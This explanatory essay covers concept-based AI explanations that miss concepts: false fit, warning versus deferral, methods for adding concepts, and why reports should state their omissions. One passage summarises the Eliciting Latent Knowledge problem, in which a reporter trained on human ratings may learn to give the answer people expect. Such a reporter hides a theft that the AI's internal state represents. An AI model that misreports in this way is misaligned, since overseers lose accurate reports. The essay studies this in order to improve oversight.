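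The rarer a concept is, the harder it is to rule out its opposite as a precondition. The rarest concept in the Montezuma experiments was present in only 0.05% of states, so its opposite was present in 99.95%. If the rare concept were present at a failure, its opposite would join the list of possible preconditions and would still be there after 500 independent successes with probability 0.78.

The confidence formula protects against this kind of luck. With π = 0.5, those 500 successes would raise the probability only to 0.56, which is a good reason to withhold the explanation. But the formula does not protect against error when the irrelevant concept tends to accompany the missing one. Suppose an action requires an unlisted property, and a listed concept is present in half of all states, including every state with that property. After 20 successes, the agent's confidence in the wrong explanation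 would be above 0.99999.

The robot arm made this kind of error in an experiment with real people, who again tried to keep the cup away from their body but started from a different position. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to protect it. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for those. Combining all the demonstrations lowered its confidence in the laptop explanation, but that explanation remained the most likely one.

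Bobu and colleagues expect false fit to become more common as robots consider more possible preferences, and say that robots will need much more input to detect it. The variety of that input matters as much as the amount. A hundred more paths that avoid both the body and the laptop would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, but one path close to the laptop and far from the body would be strong evidence against it. An agent with a simulator could look for such cases by testing whether the action still works when the suspected precondition is absent.

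### When to act with a warning

When a system detects a gap, abstaining is not always the safest response. It can also answer and tell the person that its concepts don't fully explain the answer. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, built a bottleneck model that does something close to this. Its encoder predicts both the concepts and the answer. When no concept has a probability of at least 0.75, the model gives the encoder's own answer without an explanation, and the user can decide whether to rely on it.

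They tested their model on CIFAR-10 photographs of living and non-living things after removing 75% of the concept labels from the training data. A standard bottleneck model was right 50.4% of the time. Their model was right 95.5% of the time but explained only 0.5% of its answers. If it had abstained whenever it lacked an explanation, people would have had to handle almost every photograph, most of which it classified correctly.

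A simple comparison of expected costs shows when a warning is better. Let L be the harm from a wrong answer, e the system's chance of error on this kind of case, and h the person's. Let d be the cost of the person's time and the delay, and r the share of the system's errors that a warning lets someone catch before they do harm. Then

cost of deferring = d + hL

cost of acting with a warning = e(1 − r)L

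Suppose L is 100, d is 5 and h is 0.1, so the expected loss from deferring is 15. If nobody can catch an error in time, the system should act only when e is below 15%. If a warning lets people catch half of the errors, it should act when e is below 30%. If people can still catch half of the errors but deferring means waiting until morning, which raises d to 35, it should act when e is below 90%.

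In the wildlife park, a camera might show a limping horse at night with something on its leg that no concept in the vocabulary describes. If the system waits for someone to review the picture in the morning, the horse could die, while calling the vet with a note about the unidentified object risks only a wasted trip. The balance would be different if the system could sedate the horse itself, because the note wouldn't undo the sedation.

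The robot arm faces a similar choice when it can't explain a push. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask when it is working with a person, and could ignore the push when it is doing a task for them. Ignoring the push seems risky if it might have been about safety, such as keeping hot coffee away from the person's body.

The hardest number to find is e. If the vocabulary has a gap, the system's confidence may be a poor guide to e, because the system computes that confidence from the concepts it has. The system's record on similar past cases that people have reviewed is a better source. That review should include a random sample of the cases the system answered confidently, since a false fit produces neither a warning nor a deferral.

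## Adding missing concepts and reporting what cannot be said

A warning or a referral deals with one case but leaves the gap in the vocabulary, so someone at the wildlife park eventually has to add "wire snare". The addition helps only if the system gives high snare scores to the same pictures that the staff would say show a snare. Any method for extending a vocabulary therefore has to specify who defines the new concept and how to check that people and the system agree on it. Sometimes no one finds an adequate word, and then the system or its developer has to decide what to tell the overseer.

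### Finding words for unnamed directions

Res-CBM, a method that Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, looks for missing concepts in a model's errors. It uses CLIP, which represents both words and pictures as lists of numbers, so that a picture's score for a word is how closely the two lists line up. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear predictor on the pictures' scores for a starting list of words.
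2. Add a few unnamed directions, such as ten for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and train them to correct the predictor's errors.
3. Replace one unnamed direction with a new one. Train the new direction to improve accuracy and also to lie close to its five nearest words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives.
4. Repeat until no unnamed directions are left.

The table compares accuracy before and after with that of a linear classifier that uses CLIP's numbers directly.

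| Dataset | Starting words | After adding concepts | Unrestricted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% |
| CUB birds | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |

The added concepts closed 70% to 75% of the gap on the first three datasets but only about 21% on the bird dataset. Shang and colleagues suggest that very similar classes are hard to separate with common words, and they describe how to choose candidate words for such tasks as an open problem.

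CLIP supplies the meaning of each new word, which may differ from what a person means by it. The discovered concept "nectar" helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, which Shang and colleagues explain by noting that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers. But photographs of bees seldom show nectar, so the score may respond to flowers instead, and an overseer told that nectar is present would be misled. The learned direction can also be close to CLIP's direction for a word without matching it. A developer could check for both problems by having people label some pictures for nectar, and by replacing the learned direction with CLIP's exact direction for the word to see whether accuracy drops.

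In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) do something similar for text. Their method, CT-CBM, turns a trained text classifier into a bottleneck model by adding concepts one at a time. They choose concepts that matter to the classifier's predictions and that the new model can reliably identify. They stop at the smallest set that covers the dataset and lets the new model approximately replicate the original.

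A small language model labels the concepts, so no person has to annotate them. If those labels also define what counts as a correct detection, a high detection score shows only that two models' outputs match. In a preprint, Bhan and colleagues also describe a residual connection that runs alongside the concepts to deal with leakage. A completeness test that counts information from such a connection could stop too early, because its unnamed information would make up for missing concepts.

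### Asking someone who knows the concept

A person who already has the concept can teach it with examples. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built PRESCA for this purpose and tested the system in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the agent has no concept for it.

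The user could label random game states, but few of them would show the agent in the storage area. PRESCA instead relies on a link to a concept it already has. The user explains that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. The system then takes these steps:

1. Let the agent wander until it picks up the broken ladder, and treat the state just before as an example of being in the storage area.
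2. Take short random walks from such states to find more likely examples, and sample random states as likely counterexamples.
3. Ask the user to label the states until there are 100 examples and 200 counterexamples.
4. Train a classifier on the labels, then retrain the agent with a large penalty for entering any state that the classifier recognises as the storage area.

After 303 labels, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area. An agent without the concept also delivered the ladder every time, but always went through the storage area. When the only known concept was that the ladder had reached its destination, which is three causal links away, PRESCA needed 382 labels and 30 user-marked image regions.

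Here the user's labels supply the concept's meaning. A developer can also hold back some of the labels and check whether the classifier agrees with them. However, Soni and colleagues used a simulated user that always answered correctly. A real user might be unsure whether a character in the doorway is in the storage area and give inconsistent labels, which the classifier would learn.

PRESCA also needs a user who knows which concept is missing, and after a failed search like the one in Montezuma's Revenge, the user may not know. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, suggest showing the user two contrasting states and asking what differs.

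Suppose the agent can't explain why walking left kills the character. It shows the user the fatal state beside one where walking left is safe, and asks for something present only in the second. The user might suggest "on a high platform". The agent then shows a safe state on a low platform, so the user drops that idea and suggests "no skull to the left". The questions continue until the user finds another counterexample or the agent has enough evidence that the concept is required. The agent can make the task easier by choosing safe states that look much like the fatal one, or by highlighting the parts of the picture that affect its decision.

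This procedure is a proposal, and Sreedharan and colleagues report no test of it. The user supplies the word, and each new pair tests whether the word fits. An irrelevant difference could still hold across many pairs, as in the earlier cases of false fit. The agent would also need labelled examples before it could recognise the concept by itself.

An expert can also volunteer a concept that the system would never have found. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus caused it and that fungicide would prevent it. The agent has to add both the fungus and the fungicide to its model and work out how they affect the harvest. In simulations on randomly generated problems, agents that started unaware of critical factors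 still learned the best policy.

Those simulations leave out the difficulty of sharing a meaning. Innes and colleagues assume that the expert is always sincere, competent and relevant, and that the agent can observe a factor as soon as it knows the factor exists. But their agent can't find out which earlier crops had the fungus. Developers face a similar problem when they add a concept to a vocabulary. Adding "wire snare" doesn't label the park's old pictures, so someone has to go back and label them before anyone can measure how much the new concept helps.

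### New words for people and machines

In all these examples, a suitable word already exists. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that a system with superhuman abilities may use concepts people have no word for, so it would have to teach people those concepts. They suggest borrowing methods from tutoring software. In an early attempt at teaching such concepts, grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero through puzzles, though Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method.

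Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words that people and machines can share. They argue that an existing word can hide a difference in meaning. For example, researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded them that the unit's "sentiment" probably differs from a person's.

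The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contain the word. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on prompts without it.

In their first experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On their test questions, Google's Gemma model never met the length limits when the prompt used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

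The second experiment trained the new word to elicit an answer unlike the previous one, using several different answers to each question written by a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ is 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and considerably raised its chance of success.

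In both experiments, people supplied the meaning by choosing the training examples and checked it by measuring the answers. In a third experiment, the meaning came from Gemma, which scored its own answers, and a new word was trained to request the kind it scored highly. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. A person can use such a word without knowing what it means, so the result is stronger evidence that people can control Gemma with the word than that they understand it.

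In reply to the objection that people can already describe anything with the words they have, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description may often be possible, but argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others. That seems right, but a concept that people can compose from existing ones isn't missing in the sense that matters here. A new word extends what the vocabulary covers only if it stands for something that no available description captures, and people would then have to learn it from examples.

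### What a model says its new word means

Later work asked models to define the words they had learned. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple kinds of answer on a small version of Gemma. They asked the model questions about each word, and another model condensed its replies into a description. They then used *plug-in evaluation*, which puts the description into the prompt in place of the word and measures whether it has the same effect.

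The table shows how far each prompt moved Gemma from its usual answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the full distance. The percentage can exceed 100% when an effect is stronger than in the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
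| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, though the one for frequent use of "like" missed most of the effect. But a description can pass this test and still mean something else to people. In an informal experiment, a word trained to produce single-sentence answers had "lack" among its synonyms. "Lack" evidently has a meaning for both Gemma and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that it doesn't have for people. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

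Plug-in evaluation therefore checks whether a description means the same thing to the model as the new word. To check whether people understand the description the same way, a developer could ask them to use it to sort new answers by whether the word applies, then compare their choices with the model's.

The researchers also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability, a concept that is hard for people to judge. Requests with the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But 63% of the answers were also short, so a person learning the word from them might conclude that it means "brief". When the researchers asked for likely answers that also contained numbers, only 4% were short, which shows that the word doesn't simply mean "brief" to the model.

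### Why a report should state its omissions

A system may have to act before anyone finds a word for what it has detected. The case for telling the overseer about the omission rests on four premises:

1. Overseers decide what to do largely from what the system reports.
2. A report can give the true value of every listed concept and leave out the fact that decides the case.
3. Without a sign to the contrary, overseers tend to assume that the report covers what matters.
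4. The system or its developer can tell them about the omission at a reasonable cost.

If all four hold, the report should state the omission. The first describes the purpose of most concept reports, and the second follows from having an incomplete vocabulary. A report on the snared horse could list hooves, a mane and no limp, and every item would be true, so checking the items for accuracy would never reveal the problem.

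The third premise is about people and may not always hold. For example, a vet who already knows that the cameras miss snares would learn nothing from a notice saying so. The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because overseers may ignore the notices and the system may not detect what it has left out.

### Familiar answers and accurate ones

Having people rate a system's reports may not train it to disclose omissions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, illustrates the problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine to a person, even if the AI's internal state represented the theft.

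The problem is to train a *reporter*, a model that reads this internal state and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Two different kinds of reporter could do well in training. A *direct translator* answers according to what the AI's state represents, while a *human simulator* gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the video.

Suppose people label 1,000 training questions. If every label is right, the translator and the simulator can both match all of them, so training doesn't favour the translator. If a hidden screen fools people into mislabelling ten questions, the simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 990. Training then favours the simulator, which repeats people's mistakes.

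A mismatch in concepts can make this worse. If the AI represents the vault in terms unlike "diamond" and "screen", learning to translate those terms may be harder than learning to predict what a person would say. The same incentive would affect reports about omissions. If the park's staff don't notice a snare on a horse's leg, they may approve of "healthy horse, nothing omitted" and give a lower score to "something on the leg that I can't describe affects this answer".

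Later facts can correct some of these ratings. If a vet finds the snare, the developer can score the report against that finding instead of the staff's first impression, but this doesn't help with facts that people never discover. The argument is also only about what training might reward, not about which kind of reporter a real system becomes. The natural language autoencoders described earlier avoid this incentive because their main training rewards reconstruction instead of human approval, but their descriptions still contain false details.

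### Will people ignore the warnings?

People who get constant warnings may stop reading them, as happens with drug-safety alerts in hospitals. A notice on every report that "the vocabulary may be incomplete" is especially easy to ignore because it doesn't help the overseer decide which cases need attention.

Warnings about individual cases can be worth reading even when most are false. The detector in the earlier example raised 575 alarms per 10,000 pictures, and missing concepts caused about 20 of them. Suppose checking an alarm costs 5, each missed case loses 500, and checking a true alarm prevents that loss four times out of five. Checking every alarm then costs 2,875 and prevents losses of 8,000. If tired staff check only a random tenth of the alarms, they prevent losses of 800.

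The objection is therefore a good reason to limit warnings to the number people can check, giving priority to cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It is a weaker reason to omit general information about the vocabulary's limits, because a developer can give that once, when an overseer starts using the system. How people would respond in practice is an open question.

### Can a system report what it doesn't know?

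A system can't describe an omission it hasn't identified, but it may still have useful information about it. The Montezuma agent can detect that none of its concepts explains a failure, even though it can't name the missing one. A developer can also measure how far the vocabulary falls short on past cases, as in the earlier comparison with nine animal concepts, and an overseer can use that measurement without knowing which concepts are missing.

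The objection is strongest in cases of false fit. Kambhampati and colleagues also warn about these cases, and suggest that a system should always keep some uncertainty about what it infers. Even so, people could be too reassured when they see no warning. The developer could reduce that risk by publishing how often the random reviews, suggested earlier, find a missing concept in cases without warnings.

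### What a useful report could contain

A report on the snared horse might tell the park's staff that the listed concepts don't account for an object near the left foreleg, that 14 of 200 reviewed cases with the same warning needed a vet, and that the system has called one but hasn't sedated the horse. It might also show an earlier picture of a horse with the same concept values and no such object. These details are invented, but researchers have tested some of the parts:

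| Part of the report | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | Comparing accuracy with and without the limits of a vocabulary | Showing overseers the gap to improve their decisions |
| Contrasting examples | Teaching chess concepts to four grandmasters through puzzles | Using paired cases to show an overseer what a report omits |
| Consequences | Simulating a rejected plan and explaining its failure in known concepts | Reporting the consequences when no known concept explains them |
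| Action taken | Abstaining, deferring and answering without an explanation | Combining a record of the action with the other three parts |

A report should give the measured gap alongside the system's accuracy and the kind of cases the gap applies to, because a developer can make some measures look perfect. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for example, the model without a residual had a perfect concept contribution, but its accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage and guessing would score 25%. Reporting only the concept contribution would have hidden the lower accuracy.

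A pair of contrasting examples can show a difference that neither side can name. The two examples should lead to different answers but match on the listed concepts and on as much else as possible. Otherwise the overseer may settle on an irrelevant difference, such as the weather. Showing several pairs would make that less likely, and asking the overseer to predict the answer for a new case would test whether they had understood the difference.

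The consequences of an action are often easier to describe than their cause. The Montezuma agent could report that a move is fatal without having a concept for the skull. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot could in principle demonstrate a plan's outcome if people can see the simulated states. The park has no simulator, so its system would have to rely on records of similar cases, and the report should include the number of cases behind each prediction.

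The report should also state whether the system acted, stopped or is waiting for an answer, and whether anyone can still reverse what it did. If the system called a vet, the staff can cancel the visit. If it is waiting for permission, they need to know how long the horse can wait.
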